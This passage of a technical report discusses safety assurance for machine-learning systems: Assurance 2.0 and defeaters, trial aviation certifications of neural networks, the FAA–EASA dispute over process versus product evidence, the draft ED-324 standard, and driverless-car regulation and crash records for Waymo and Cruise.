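The figure is 95% if one underlying mistake would make all ten false together, and 50% if no two can be false at once. The expert's ten judgements are the same each time, so the answer depends mostly on an assumption about how the doubts are related, and experts seldom have data on that. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence and showed that they can give implausible results. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* treats such calculation as a research topic and many judgements as likely to remain qualitative.

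### Arguing against one's own case

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for reforming assurance cases, accepts much of this criticism. It asks engineers to search systematically for defeaters and record their answers. It also asks for mainly deductive arguments, in which the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. Any remaining doubt is then about whether the smaller claims are true.

The tug's case would fail this test. Even if the detector finds everyone at 10 metres and the tug stops within 8, a mechanic could step out from behind a cart 5 metres ahead. To make the argument deductive, the engineers would have to add a claim that nobody can appear so close, which they would quickly see is false. They could then make the tug slow down beside parked carts.

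*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that Assurance 2.0 also uses counter-cases, which are whole arguments for the opposite conclusion. Leveson wanted something similar. Engineers can look for evidence for a counter-case with adaptive stress testing, which Agogino and colleagues recommend. In this method, a learning algorithm varies the conditions in a simulator to make the system fail. The search is not guided by the developers' belief that their system is safe, but it can only find failures that the simulator can produce.

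Engineers have to refute each defeater, reduce its effect or accept it openly as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies these rules to a claim that monitoring will detect every novel cyberattack within a day. Its worked example assumes that the remaining doubt is minor and concerns only the monitoring's speed. Under Assurance 2.0, practitioners decide how much doubt is acceptable, so two teams could apply it to the same system and reach different decisions.

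A search for defeaters can also become a formality. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which make a case look more thoroughly challenged than it is, and of confidence figures that people can manipulate. It proposes recording each doubt, its possible impact, the assumptions behind it and the reason for raising or dismissing it. A later reviewer could then reopen the doubt about the 30 test subjects if the airport started hiring staff with different uniforms.

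Independent reviewers are more likely than the developers to raise awkward doubts, and UL 4600 includes independent assessment. But the Nimrod also had an independent adviser, so independence alone is not enough. Reviewers also need the time, access and expertise to check the evidence themselves. Researchers could measure how well reviews work by planting errors such as the 30-person sample in assurance cases and counting how many the reviewers find.

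## Trial certifications in aviation, and the dispute over process and product

A few projects have submitted evidence about a learned component to an aviation authority, or assessed the component against the standards an authority would apply. The component that got furthest only gives pilots advice. The projects also revealed a disagreement between the FAA and EASA over whether an authority should mainly examine how a network was developed or how the finished network behaves.

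### A network that recommends a cruising altitude

An airliner's most fuel-efficient altitude depends on its weight, the wind and the temperature. Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests that altitude to the crew. The company used a compact neural network in place of a conventional algorithm that needed much more computing. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, explain that the company and the FAA deliberately chose a function of low criticality. The function is at level D because the pilot can reject a bad suggestion.

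Kyle Ford of Collins told a business-aviation conference that the function gave pilots no new capability (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). He said Collins wanted to test the route to certification and worked with the FAA for more than a year.

Collins began with a white paper in three parts. One described the network's design, intended use and operational design domain. Another covered the source and preparation of the training data, and the training tools and settings. The last gave test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA and Collins then agreed on an issue paper, a document recording how an applicant will settle a certification question that existing guidance does not answer. The approved paper, under special project number SP06883WI-Q, states how this evidence can show that the network meets the rules. It applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum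 standards for particular kinds of equipment. Although the network was a small part of a larger program, the FAA did not relax its demands.

Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that existing processes can certify a machine-learning algorithm. The issue paper falls slightly short of showing this, because it settles only the method, and a manufacturer must still use that method to get a product approved. Bezzecchi and colleagues also omit the network's size, the number of tests and the error rate, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the FAA was. The agreement is consistent with Dmitriev and colleagues' conclusion that existing standards can accommodate a level D network.

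### Daedalean's landing system

The FAA's joint study with Daedalean, the Zurich company that developed EASA's W-shaped process, dealt with the harder task of guiding a landing by camera. Landing accounts for 41% of accidents to small non-commercial aeroplanes, according to EASA figures that Balduzzi and colleagues cite, and most light aircraft carry no instrument that helps with it. Daedalean's system needs only a forward-facing camera, so it could also serve as a backup when satellite navigation fails or is jammed.

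One neural network finds the runway in the image. Once the system has locked on, a second network estimates the runway's geometry from a close crop. Conventional software converts the geometry into the aircraft's position, smooths the result over time, and shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path. A separate monitor checks whether the images resemble those the networks were trained to handle.

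The study ran from September 2020 to September 2021, with flight tests in Florida that FAA researchers attended. One goal was to find out whether the W-shaped process could satisfy the intent of the FAA's certification process. Daedalean's engineers applied each step to the landing system, compared the steps with DO-178C's objectives, and analysed the hazards of using the system to assist a pilot and to land without one. They concluded that the work, though limited in scope, supplied all the elements of a complete safety assessment.

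All the listed authors worked for Daedalean, so the developer was assessing its own product and process. The system was still in its design phase, and the report carries a notice that it does not represent FAA policy. The public record is much fuller than the one for the Collins network, but the work ended in a research report, with no agreed means of compliance.

### What became of PilotEye

In July 2021, Daedalean and the avionics maker Avidyne announced what was to be Daedalean's first commercial product, a traffic detector called the PilotEye Vision System. AIN's *Avidyne Teams with Daedalean To Offer AI-based Pilot Eye Vision System* (2021) says they would offer it for existing light aircraft as well as new electric ones. AVweb's *Avidyne, Daedalean To Develop AI-Based Avionics Vision Systems* quotes the companies' description of it as a "never-tired, never-distracted second set of eyes".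 It would look for other aircraft, hazards such as birds, and places to land in an emergency.

*First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* (Warwick) gave early 2025 as the expected certification date for the traffic detector. By August 2025, Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, was aiming for the end of the year, according to an interview in *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025). He said Daedalean now had guidance from both authorities on how to certify its systems. The company was flying over deserts, mountains and other terrain in Europe and the United States to collect data. It tested each trained network on separate data and then locked it before installation.

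By then Daedalean was being sold to Destinus, a European drone maker. AIN's *Drone Developer Destinus Buys Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Daedalean* (2025) reported an agreement of 5 August worth about $225 million. The sale closed in December. ASDNews (2025) reported that civil work on pilot assistance and navigation would continue and that the merger would speed up military uses such as guidance for interceptors. In ASDNews' *Destinus Completes Acquisition of Daedalean* (2026), Destinus's chief executive spoke of using the technology in interceptors, cruise missiles and drones, and of improving civil aviation.

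Neither company appears to have announced a certificate for the traffic detector, so the best-known attempt to certify a camera-based network has not yet produced a public example of the evidence an authority will accept. A company can miss such a date for commercial reasons or because the authority needs longer, so the delay does not show that the detector failed a test.

### Two networks for reading runway signs

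Researchers at the Technical University of Munich and a NASA contractor tried a different approach without involving a certification authority. *Runway Sign Classifier* takes a network that reads the signs beside runways and upgrades it from level D to level C. At level D, the network only shows the signs to the pilot, while at level C it can warn the crew or brake automatically if the aircraft is about to pass a holding sign without clearance.

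The upgrade relies on redundancy. Two networks examine each image, and a conventional safety monitor compares their outputs. If their readings of the sign differ, or they place it in clearly different parts of the image, the monitor marks the output as invalid. The study argues that, with this arrangement, each network needs only level D assurance for the whole system to reach level C.

This works only if the networks rarely make the same mistake, so the study used two that were as different as possible. One has 19 main layers and finds signs in one step, while the other has 50 and takes two steps. Different people built them in different programming languages and trained them on images from different flight simulators. The requirements also call for different computer hardware.

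To decide whether the two networks agree on a sign's position, the monitor divides the area that their boxes share by the total area that the boxes cover. It accepts any result of at least 0.32. Two boxes of the same size, with one shifted sideways by half its width, score

0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.33,

so they count as agreeing. The study chose this limit to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. On the curve it fitted to the test results, about 2% of signs fall below the limit. (The published standard deviation of 0.54 must be an error, because scores between 0 and 1 cannot vary that much. The fitted curve implies 0.15.) The limit therefore controls how often the system goes silent, but it gives no assurance about how often both networks misread a sign in the same way. Fog could easily cause that, since it hides the sign from both.

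The study's handling of data is more convincing. It treats the datasets as software requirements and writes explicit requirements for their contents: three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three bands each for distance, height and sideways offset. These make 1,296 combinations. Engineers tag every image with the requirements it meets, so a reviewer can trace the "foggy weather" requirement to the foggy images and back. This restores some traceability, but it does not extend from the data to the weights.

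The demonstration is still far from a usable product. All the images come from simulators and show signs 10 to 16 metres away. An aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second, reacts in one second and brakes at 1 m/s² needs 17.5 metres to stop, so it would roll past a holding sign first detected 16 metres away. EASA would also object to the central step, because the agency allows no reduction in assurance level for items inside a machine-learning constituent.

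### What the authorities have approved

EASA has applied its concept paper to certification projects from several manufacturers, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. It is unclear whether any followed. Ryan, writing in September 2026 about EASA's conference on AI, describes ten systems competing for an award, including one that helps crews compare their options, but mentions no certified product. As of December 2026, neither authority appears to have announced the approval of a neural network for a safety-related function on board an aircraft. The Collins issue paper is the clearest documented step towards such an approval.

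A broader definition of machine learning would change this answer. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says that machine learning produced the risk models in ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems whose standards the industry has adopted. But ACAS X works from lookup tables, so engineers can read and check the advice for any entry, which they cannot do with the weights of a neural network.

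### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA published the roadmap in July 2024, after meetings with industry. The roadmap starts from existing aviation rules, which require equipment to perform its intended function and to keep the effects of failures acceptable. The FAA expects these rules to be adequate for learned components, and says developers should use existing processes except where they prove inadequate.

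The roadmap acknowledges that a designer cannot derive a network's detailed requirements from those of the aircraft, and that current guidance on software and complex hardware is therefore inadequate. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that safety assurance for such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

To fill the gap, the FAA works through individual projects. A company proposes a function and the evidence for it, and negotiates an issue paper with the FAA. Once several projects have covered the same kind of use, the FAA plans to generalise the results in a certification position paper, and later in an advisory circular for all applicants. The roadmap scheduled the first position papers for early 2026 and gave no date for the circulars. The roadmap argues that AI techniques and uses vary too much for a single guideline to define the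 necessary evidence.

Because of this flexibility, early applicants cannot know in advance what will be enough, and the roadmap acknowledges that this uncertainty is a barrier to the market. EASA's applicants can at least start from a list of numbered objectives, but EASA also settles the details project by project, by writing parts of its concept paper into special conditions.

The roadmap separates "learned" systems from "learning" ones. A learned system has fixed weights in service, so the FAA can assess it once as part of the design, and each new version the same way. A learning system keeps changing, so nobody can assess every version, and the developer would have to show that the learning mechanism itself is safe. The FAA treats this as a research problem that will take more than three years and may need new regulations. In 2024 it thought the authorities might agree on methods for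 critical learned systems within three to five years.

Gouverneur wants to load improved versions of Daedalean's networks into aircraft periodically. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, who spoke alongside Ford, hopes for a way to do this without full recertification. Under the roadmap, a system updated this way still counts as learned, and every version needs its own assurance. The FAA recognises that this will limit how often companies can release new versions.

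The FAA also wants developers to gain experience where accidents would do least harm. On a small drone, level D may be enough even for a system whose failure could cause loss of control. A learned component could therefore steer a small drone while a similar component in an airliner was still limited to giving advice.

Another principle is to avoid treating AI as a person. The FAA would not call a system a copilot or a member of the crew, because that could blur the designer's responsibility and lead pilots to expect it to fail as a human would. EASA says Level 2 systems "cooperate" and "collaborate" with their users, which is the sort of language the FAA avoids.

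Since 2024 the FAA has sponsored research on more critical uses, including the hypothetical level A runway-alignment system that Paul and colleagues analysed with the Overarching Properties. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the two authorities have also agreed to hold regular leadership reviews of certification pathways and flight-deck automation.

### The argument for judging the product

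Through learning assurance, EASA asks developers to show that they found and corrected errors in the learning process. The FAA worries that this gives too much weight to development and too little to the network that will fly. At its meetings with industry, the FAA set out six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to write requirements for each one and show that the deployed system meets them. The table applies the six characteristics to a network that recommends cruising altitudes, with requirements invented for illustration.

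| Characteristic | What it describes | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the development data | 99% of recommendations match the conventional algorithm |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the operational design domain | Only altitudes the aircraft can reach; no recommendation outside the domain |
| Expected error | Statistical error when the model is in use | Average fuel penalty below 0.5% on new flights |
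| Level of confidence | How good the model's calculation is, in statistical terms | 95% confidence that the error limit holds |
| Sensitivity | Change in output when an input changes slightly | A 1% error in weight moves the recommendation by at most one flight level |
| Data completeness | Coverage of the valid inputs by the data | Data for every combination of weight and temperature band |

Ford made the simplest argument for this approach. A pilot cares that a function works and gives a warning if it fails, not whether it uses a neural network or ordinary code. He would therefore verify each feature by its behaviour and its effect on the aircraft's safety. Suppose two companies submit networks with identical weights, one with perfect training records and one with none. The two networks will give the same answer to every input on the same computer, so they are equally safe.

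Requirements based on measured characteristics also apply to any technique. A limit on expected error can stay the same for reinforcement learning, whereas a process standard written for networks trained on labelled examples needs a new edition.

This argument is strongest for a function like the Collins one. Engineers can run the conventional algorithm to get the right answer for any input, so they can test the network on fresh cases for as long as they like. Three million independent cases without an unacceptable error would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate of such errors is below one in a million. If the algorithm takes one second per case, a single processor could produce the answers in 35 days.

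The characteristics need careful definition even then. If cruising levels are 2,000 feet apart, a tiny change in weight will sometimes move the correct recommendation from 35,000 feet to 37,000. A perfect network would therefore fail a requirement that small changes in input always cause small changes in output. The FAA's definition of unintended behaviour is also unusual, because it covers only outputs produced when the input is outside the operational design domain. A detector that reports a taxiway as a runway in clear daylight would have an error by this definition, but no unintended behaviour.

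### The argument for examining the process

A measured error rate is reliable only if the test behind it was sound. If the company without records reports that its detector finds 99% of runways, the FAA cannot tell whether some test images were also used in training, who checked the labels, or whether the company tried 50 networks and reported the best. The other company's identical network is just as safe, but only that company can show how it obtained its score. The FAA's own list partly supports this point, because it includes data completeness, which is a property of the data and cannot be measured on the deployed network.

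An authority could get around the missing records by testing the network on new data of its own. Such data is easy to collect for cruising altitudes but expensive for cameras. Jon Damush of the avionics company uAvionix told the same conference panel that an earlier company, Iris Automation, had flown more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train its traffic detectors. Even if engineers had kept all of them for testing, and a detector had missed none in 17,000 independent encounters, the result would only show a miss rate below about one in 5,700.

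Conventional certification relies on process because of the same limit on testing. Records are also useful after approval. If a detector starts missing white aircraft against snow, investigators can check whether the training data contained any such examples.

The argument's weakness is that learning assurance has no track record yet, so an authority that treats well-kept records as a sign of a low failure rate is relying on confidence gained from conventional software.

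The two authorities' positions overlap. EASA asks for measured performance and bounds on generalisation as well as records, and Collins gave the FAA an account of its data and training as well as test results. The authorities differ over which evidence should matter most, and the answer probably depends on the function. Measurements could be nearly all the evidence that matters for a level D network that imitates a known algorithm, but for a camera-based network they fall well short of the most demanding targets and are meaningful only with good records.

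### The joint draft standard

The SAE and EUROCAE committee has been writing a common industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, since it finished its statement of concerns in 2021. The standard would do for trained models what DO-178C does for software, and both authorities would accept it. It uses EASA's terms, including "learning assurance" and "machine-learning constituent", and follows the W-shaped process. Once the trained model is ready for implementation, the existing software and hardware standards apply.

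SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA about the seventh draft, describes a standard whose first issue covers only supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service. It excludes information security and human factors. A developer must first do the usual hazard analysis, and cannot use the standard if the result is above level C. The committee argues that these limits guard against the risks of a new technology. It also answers the FAA's criticism by calling the draft performance-based. A model qualifies if it meets its thresholds for performance and acceptable error, so even a "correct" model will sometimes be wrong.

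The draft's limit for aircraft matches EASA's initial limit for supervised learning. Ground systems, such as those for air traffic control, use other scales, on which 1 is the strictest level. The draft covers levels as strict as assurance level 3 on one scale and software assurance level 2 on another. Publishing the standard would not raise EASA's own limits for ground systems, so a developer would have to satisfy whichever limit is stricter.

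Progress has been slow. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened a public consultation that August, and the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. The worked examples and a study of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027, so the first users may have to apply the standard for several months without the examples.

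Both authorities have reservations that may remain after publication. EASA has worried that the standard would arrive too late for its rulemaking, and wants it to keep covering ground systems as well as aircraft. The FAA's objection to the standard's emphasis on process is harder to address, because most of the document is about process. As a compromise, the FAA could accept the standard for the development work and also require measurements of the six characteristics.

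If the authorities do not agree, a manufacturer may have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same network. Bezzecchi and colleagues think the extra cost could keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether, even where it would make flying safer. They recommend joint trial projects and more detailed issue papers from the authorities on common uses. The US aerospace industry association, AIA, asks regulators to recognise each other's safety findings, using existing agreements where possible. That would let a company design to one authority's method and sell in both markets, but each authority would have to trust an assessment based on evidence it might not have chosen.

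## Driverless cars in service: approval rules and the safety record

No aviation authority appears to have approved a neural network for a safety-related function on board an aircraft, yet cars that depend on neural networks have carried the public without a driver since 2020. The difference comes from the approval rules, not from better evidence on the carmakers' part. US law lets a company put a new kind of car on the road without federal approval, and regulators then judge it largely by how it performs in service. European and UN rules require more evidence beforehand.

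### Self-certification and state permits

American carmakers certify for themselves that each car meets federal standards for things like brakes, lights and airbags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards. None of its standards covers how well a computer drives, so a car with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals can meet them all even if its software drives badly.

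States decide who may drive on their roads. California has separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering cars to the public. Under the rules it introduced in 2018, a company that wanted to offer cars to the public had to describe their operational design domain and certify, from its own test results, that they were safe for public roads. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can restrict or suspend a permit. Arizona requires less, mainly a written statement that the cars meet set conditions and a plan for how police should deal with them.

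Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. However, companies do not have to report how far their cars drive, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, points out in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for other companies.

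### Type approval in Europe and the UN rules

In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, adopted in August 2022, sets the approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer documents its safety concept, and the authority assesses it and audits the company's safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding and controlling hazards. An annex lists traffic scenarios that the assessment must at least cover. Manufacturers must also report on safety in service and show that their simulators are credible. As adopted, the regulation covered only small series, which for passenger cars meant 1,500 vehicles of each type per year, and local authorities could still decide where the vehicles operated.

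The regulation suggests a target of no more than one death per ten million hours of operation, but lets manufacturers argue for another measure. By the rule of three, confirming that target would take 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would take about five and a half years to log those hours. The authority therefore has to approve the car on other evidence, and manufacturers use the target mostly to guide their own risk estimates.

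The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted global rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules take the form of two instruments because countries belong to different treaties. One is a type-approval regulation, number 185 according to the rule-tracking service GlobalAutoRegs. The other is a Global Technical Regulation under a treaty that includes the United States, Canada and China. A country that votes for a technical regulation must consider adopting it but still has to write its own rule, so the vote did not end American self-certification.

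*First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the rules take effect in January 2027, so as of December 2026 no authority can have approved a car under them.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, explains that both UN instruments rely on a safety case rather than a single performance figure. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) adds that manufacturers must have audited safety management throughout a system's life, monitor its performance and store driving data. UL 4600 also requires a safety case, but the standard is voluntary.

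| | US federal rules | Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | UN rules of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Not required | Documented safety concept, which the authority assesses | Required |
| Scenarios | None set | Minimum list, which the manufacturer extends | Virtual, track and road tests |
| Audit of safety management | None | Required | Required |
| In-service reporting | Crashes, but not mileage | Required | Required |
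| Training data | No requirement | No objectives like EASA's | None listed in published summaries |

The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* lists management systems, tests, a safety case and monitoring, but no separate examination of training data. An auditor could still ask about the data if the manufacturer's safety case relies on them. The EU's AI Act may eventually add explicit requirements, including some on data governance, because Article 109 makes roughly the same provision for vehicles as Article 108 makes for aviation.

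### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

The largest published record comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

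The count includes any crash that injured anyone, whoever was at fault. Waymo's researchers calculated the human rate from police reports and traffic volumes in the counties where the cars operate, excluding freeways. They gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, since crash rates are usually higher in dense districts. The adjusted human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would have been a poor comparison.

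| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo plots 95% confidence intervals for these figures. The intervals can also be estimated from the published rates, which imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,023. If the human rate is exact, the 95% interval for Waymo's expected number of crashes is about 157 to 212, a reduction of 79% to 85%. For serious crashes the numbers are only about 3 and 58, so the interval for the reduction is wider, from 85% to 99%.

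Chance is therefore not the main worry. A greater one is whether the human rate is right. NHTSA estimates that police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate to allow for them. Without that correction, the rate would be

3.77 × 0.68 ≈ 2.56 injury crashes per million miles,

and the reduction would be 74%. The result is smaller but hardly in doubt.

The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. That average is the right benchmark for whether Waymo's cars reduce injuries on today's roads, but an alert driver in a new car would set a higher standard. An insurance study covering 25 million miles partly addresses this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the study's finding that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in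 general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

Another objection is that Waymo drives many of its miles with no occupants to injure. But crashes with an airbag deployment fell by about as much as injury crashes, and airbags in a Waymo car deploy even when it is empty.

### A check by the insurers' institute

Waymo analysed its own record, using its mileage and the crash reports it must send to NHTSA. It publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation, and journals have published earlier versions of the method. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites the first of these comparisons, which found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The figure has changed little while the distance has grown almost fortyfold, but this doesn't rule out a persistent error in the method.

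The insurers' institute used a different method in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The three researchers started with 1,692 federal records from several companies, removed duplicates, and excluded events such as a car scraping its underside in a parking lot. They read the remaining 736 crash descriptions and counted a crash if at least two of them judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles through 2024, 68% fewer than human drivers. Allowing for chance with the same calculation as above, the reduction is between about 60% and 76%. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to the company's own figure.

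In San Francisco the reduction for all police-reportable crashes was only 35%. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area and did not adjust for where the cars drove, so the human crash rate they used may have been too low for a fleet concentrated in the dense city. Waymo's adjustment for location is meant to correct this, but it makes Waymo's larger reductions depend partly on a model of how risk varies between neighbourhoods.

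The two studies are not fully independent, because both rely on crashes that Waymo reported and miles that Waymo counted. An injury crash that Waymo hid would be missing from both. Still, the institute had no product to defend, made different assumptions, and reached nearly the same result for injuries. Together, the studies are much stronger evidence than any carmaker could offer before its cars entered service.

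### Why nobody can yet compare deaths

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes. Its 271 million miles are close to the 275 million in RAND's calculation, but RAND's figure assumes no deaths. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over Waymo's mileage, and an equally dangerous fleet would have a one-in-five chance of recording one death or none. RAND's national rate also covers freeways and country roads, which Waymo's comparison leaves out.

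The serious-injury figure is useful indirect evidence about deaths, since it includes them and many deadly crashes begin like crashes that only injure. But the ratio of deaths to serious injuries may differ between driverless cars and human drivers. It should be lower for a driverless car that rarely speeds, though it could be higher for one that occasionally drives at full speed into a place where people are working.

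### California's freeway bar

Waymo began offering freeway rides around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. On 18 May 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones, and the company paused freeway service. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that a federal recall filing in June described more than a dozen such incursions. Waymo changed the cars and later resumed freeway rides.

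On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from every freeway in California. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026), the DMV stressed that the November incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions that had followed incidents in May.

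Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and it also suspended freeway rides in its other markets (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The ban will remain until the company shows that it has corrected the problem. According to Potter, the DMV has given no timeline for its review.

None of this contradicts the 82% figure, which is for surface streets. But including the freeways would have made little difference to it. An incursion that hurts nobody does not count as an injury crash, and even occasional injuries would disappear into the average. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tenth of a fleet's miles are on freeways, the cars meet one closure every 10,000 freeway miles, they enter one closure in 20, and one incursion in 50 injures somebody. Each million miles of driving then adds

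(100,000 / 10,000) × (1/20) × (1/50) = 0.01 injury crashes.

Waymo's rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.68, and the reduction would still round to 82%. But the fleet would drive into a closure once every two million miles, which is more than once a week at the pace Waymo reached in early 2026.

The relevant number for the workers behind the cones is the one closure in 20. It also means something different from the equivalent number for human drivers, because one driver's mistake is little help in predicting what the next driver will do. Waymo's cars share their software, and three of them entered the same closure on the same day. As with redundant computers, if one car misreads a layout of cones, the cars behind it probably will too.

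Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The phrase reasonably describes how rarely they happened but not their cause, since there had already been more than a dozen cases and a recall. In the terms of ISO 21448, freeway closures were a known hazardous scenario by June at the latest. The search for unknown scenarios had identified this one, at some risk to the workers, but the correction had failed.

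A test of the correction should count the closures the cars encounter rather than the miles they drive. Three hundred varied closures without an incursion would show, with 95% confidence, that the cars enter no more than one in 100. At the hypothetical rate above, the cars would have to drive three million freeway miles to encounter that many, but staged closures could supply many of them sooner. Waymo was still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it could collect this evidence during the pause.

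The DMV's restriction matched the available evidence fairly well. It let the cars keep driving on surface streets, where they have a long record, but banned them from the roads where they had repeated a dangerous error. The total number of injuries alone would not have justified any action.

### Cruise and the limits of reporting

Cruise, then owned by General Motors, lost its permits after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise had built in this fallback, which is normally a safe response to a fault or minor crash, but it was dangerous here because the software did not recognise that she was under the car.

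The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise said it had shown officials the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the video but had connection problems, and that they had not mentioned the dragging. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete crash reports to NHTSA. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December. Teoh and colleagues count two crashes, Cruise's and Uber's in Tempe, that were each enough to shut down a driverless program.

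A table of crashes would have recorded the pedestrian's injuries as one entry. The sequence of events revealed the fault in the car's fallback response, and a report that ended at the car's first stop would have hidden it. In-service reporting therefore depends on the company's honesty as well as on its sensors. The data-storage requirement in the UN rules could help investigators check a company's account, if they can get the data and interpret them.

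Even with complete reports, a regulator could not have compared Cruise's overall record with Waymo's. The insurers' institute identified 50 police-reportable Cruise crashes from 2021 to 2024, but it could not calculate a crash rate because it lacked mileage data.

### What driving in service adds

Developers can test how a driverless car responds to a scenario, but they have to estimate how often that scenario will occur. In service, the car encounters scenarios at their real frequency, including those nobody listed. Other drivers also react to the car, and a simulator can only approximate their reactions. Data from service can show where the remaining harm comes from.

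Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end injury crashes, with 88 instead of 169. Waymo's rate of rear-end crashes is about half the human one, but they make up nearly half of its injury crashes and only about a sixth of the human total, so the proportions alone could make its cars seem prone to them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares such proportions and explains that a type of crash makes up a smaller share of crashes when its rate falls faster than the total.

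In their own sample, Teoh and colleagues separated rear-end crashes by which car hit the other. Waymo's cars ran into the back of other cars 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. The second figure is hard to obtain before launch because it depends on how ordinary drivers behave behind a driverless car. It also suggests that driverless cars could improve, for example by braking earlier and more gently when another car is close behind.

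### New software and new places

Waymo pools data from every software release since it began driving without a human driver, because splitting the miles by release would leave too few crashes in each group. More than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026, which makes the pooling less misleading. But the average crash rate could stay low for some time after a bad update, because it would still include miles driven with earlier software.

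Suppose a new release doubles the rate of injury crashes. Over its first 10 million miles, the fleet would have about 13 of them instead of 7. If the company investigates whenever the count reaches 12, it will raise a false alarm for about 4% of sound releases and miss the bad one nearly a third of the time. At its recent pace, Waymo drives 10 million miles in less than three weeks, so a large fleet can detect such a change fairly quickly, while a small fleet might need a year. Even Waymo would learn almost nothing about serious injuries over that distance, because at its past rate it would expect about 0.1 of them.

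Before each release, Waymo tests the candidate against acceptance criteria and sets out in a safety case why it is safe enough. It does not use the crash comparison to make that decision. The record in service is then a check on the process. A long run of good releases is some reason to trust the next one, and learning assurance in aviation still lacks such a track record. The freeway incidents count against the process, because it approved a correction that did not work.

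The safety record is also limited to the cars' operating domain. Waymo acknowledges that the cities in its comparison have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its own figures nor the human ones include much driving in snow. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* treats this as a problem for insurers, who must decide how much weight to give an old record when the cars move into new conditions. Some of the record should carry over, since a car that yields to pedestrians in Phoenix will probably do so in a northern city on a dry day, but the 271 million miles driven on surface streets don't show how well it would detect pedestrians in a snowstorm.
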